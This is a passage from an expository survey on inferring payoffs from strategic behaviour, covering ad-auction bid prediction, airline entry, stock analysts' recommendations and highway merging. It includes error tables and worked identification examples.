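Here $u_t'$ is the slope of the payoff, which depends on the inferred value per click, and η is a step size fitted to each bidder. A rival model assumes that the advertiser switches immediately to the bid that would have been best in the previous hour. Other methods extrapolate from past bids without using payoffs.

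In the ordinary test, the models predicted the last tenth of each bidder's hours. In the harder test, they learned from bids made at night and predicted bids on days when the bidder bid significantly more. The table gives average percentage errors without outliers, which are comparable within a column but not between columns:

| Method | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, past bids only | 10.4% | 20.3% |
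| Linear model, past bids only | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Gradual adjustment, inferred values | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Immediate best reply, inferred values | 27.4% | 19.7% |

In the ordinary test, the two best methods in the table don't use payoffs. The last two methods use the same inferred values, but one has more than twice the error of the other. A prediction therefore tests the payoffs together with the assumptions about how the bidder responds to them, and a mistake in either could cause a poor forecast.

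The night-to-day test is better evidence, because the gradual-adjustment model typically matched the higher level of daytime bids after learning only from night bids. But it also used hourly data on clicks and prices, which the methods based on past bids lacked. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network similar data, its error was only slightly higher than the gradual-adjustment model's. Most of the advantage seems to have come from data on how the market had changed, which can be used without estimating what the advertiser wants. The auction rules also stayed the same from night to day.

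Noti and Syrgkanis tried a second payoff function, in which advertisers care how visible their ads are as well as how many clicks they get. This reduced the average error in the ordinary test from 12.0% to 10.8% and improved the predictions for 68% of bidders. They conclude that advertisers place some value on being seen. If so, the original values per click were inferred from the wrong payoff function, even though they predicted bids reasonably well.

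The new payoff function adds a term proportional to the squared distance from a target level of visibility, and the fitted strength of this term can't be negative. As published, the formula therefore rewards advertisers for missing their target. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the new payoff function is less plausible than the old one even though it predicts better.

### Firms and stock analysts

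Economists who study competition between firms often use the same equations as QRE, but they interpret the random term ε as private information about profits, where QRE usually treats it as a mistake. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, illustrate this with airlines deciding whether to serve a city. If $\sigma_i$ is the probability that airline i enters, then

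$$\ln\frac{\sigma_i}{1-\sigma_i} = s\cdot\beta + \delta\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma_j,$$

where s lists features of the market such as population, β is their effect on profit, and δ is the effect of each rival's entry. To fit β and δ, the analyst plugs in the observed entry frequencies as the airlines' beliefs.

Bajari and colleagues assume that the errors are independent across firms and actions and come from a known family of distributions, because choices alone can't determine both the payoffs and the errors. Using the logit formula without a separate λ also fixes the precision at 1, so the estimates measure profit in units of noise and can't show how many dollars a firm loses when a rival enters.

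Even when the errors are known, the analyst may not be able to separate the effect of the market from the effect of the rival. Suppose an airline enters small cities 50% of the time and large cities 62% of the time, while its only rival enters them 40% and 60% of the time. Two explanations fit these rates. In the first, the rival has no effect, and a large city raises the airline's log odds of entry by 0.5. In the second, the rival's entry lowers the log odds by 2, and a large city raises them by 0.9. If the rival went bankrupt, the airline would enter large cities 62% of the time under the first explanation and 85% under the second.

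The solution is to find a variable that affects only one firm's profit, like the rents in Xie's method. For the airlines, this could be the rival's productivity. A more efficient rival enters more often, and any response by the first airline in cities of the same size reveals δ. *Identification and Estimation of Games with Incomplete Information Using Excluded Regressors* (Lewbel and Tang, 2012) shows that such variables can identify the error distribution as well as the payoffs when each player has two actions. Each variable must add to one player's payoff separately from everything else and be independent of the private information. It must also vary widely enough to outweigh that information, and few real variables are likely to vary that much.

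Bajari and colleagues applied their method to analysts' recommendations for technology stocks between 1998 and 2003, when critics accused analysts of praising companies to win business for their employers' investment banks. In the model, a recommendation depends on the company's prospects, the analyst's own earnings forecast, any banking relationship between the company and the analyst's employer, and what the analyst expects other analysts to recommend. Analysts have a reason to conform because employers usually judge them against their peers. Bajari and colleagues find that such strategic motives appear to be important.

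An analyst's banking relationship with a company is a natural candidate for a variable that affects that analyst alone, but companies with good prospects may attract bankers, and analysts may know about those prospects from news that the data don't capture. Analysts would then be more favourable towards companies with which their peers had banking ties, even if nobody wanted to conform. The same pattern could arise if analysts wanted to conform and their errors were independent, or if they had no wish to conform and their errors were shared. If regulators stopped banks from rewarding favourable research, analysts with banking ties would become less favourable either way, but the others would follow only if they wanted to conform.

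A failed forecast after such a reform wouldn't show that the payoffs were wrong either, because these games can have several equilibria and the payoffs alone don't determine which one people will reach under the new rules. Bajari and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds all the equilibria for a given set of payoffs.

### Drivers merging onto a highway

When a car merges onto a busy highway, the driver behind has to decide whether to make room, and each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended maximum-entropy inference to games with continuous movements. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) developed a version of logit QRE for these games. Each driver chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is the expected total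 cost from then on, given how the others drive.

If the cars' motion is linear and the cost functions are quadratic, each driver's actions follow a normal distribution. The average action is what the driver would do without noise, and the spread is wider when deviations raise the driver's cost less. Doubling a driver's cost function therefore leaves the average action unchanged and halves the variance. Mehr and colleagues fix everyone's temperature at 1, so an erratic driver will seem to care less about the outcome than a consistent one.

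One study fitted the model to 87 merges at a single highway ramp in China, using nine features covering progress, comfort and safety. The drivers' true payoffs were unknown, so the study compared the predicted movements with the real ones over five seconds. The model predicted positions much better than one that treated other cars as moving obstacles, but only about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car ahead that doesn't involve a game.

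The game model also did worst on the distance between the merging car and the car behind it, which should depend heavily on how the two drivers interact. The real average was 7.4 metres, while the game model predicted 8.7, the car-following formula 6.8 and the obstacle model 7.0. Even in simulations, where Mehr and colleagues had chosen the costs themselves, they compared only the resulting behaviour, not the cost weights.

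Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, tried to infer how much drivers care about each other. They describe a driver's utility as

$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}},$$

where the angle φ is the driver's social value orientation, a measure from psychology. A selfish driver has an angle of 0°, a driver who weights both rewards equally has 45°, and a competitive driver who wants to come out ahead has −45°. Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward functions from human driving by maximum-entropy methods. They then estimated each driver's angle by finding which one best reproduced the driver's movements.

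The test used 92 merges on a US highway, with a model without interaction as the baseline. Modeling the merges as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it by 25%.

The last improvement makes the angle harder to interpret as a preference. In one merge, the driver behind looked selfish after two seconds, looked more considerate by the fifth second while dropping back, and looked selfish again once the other car had merged. People's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that quickly. The driver may have noticed the other car late, or may have been selfish all along and dropped back only after realising that the other car was going to force its way in. In either case, the angle would help predict the next few seconds but wouldn't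 measure a lasting attitude.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. This may reflect the situation more than the drivers' personalities, since a driver running out of lane has more to lose by waiting. In simulations with a known angle, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other, and it drifted from the true value afterwards.

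Even a fixed level of concern for other drivers can be hard to tell apart from noise. Suppose making room lowers a driver's payoff by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 3, and the driver makes room 40% of the time. The driver could be selfish with precision λ = 0.41, or could give the other person's payoff a weight of 0.3 and be ten times as precise. If engineers lengthened the ramp so that making room raised the merging driver's payoff by only 1, the selfish driver would still make room 40% of the time, but the considerate driver would do so only about 6% of the time.
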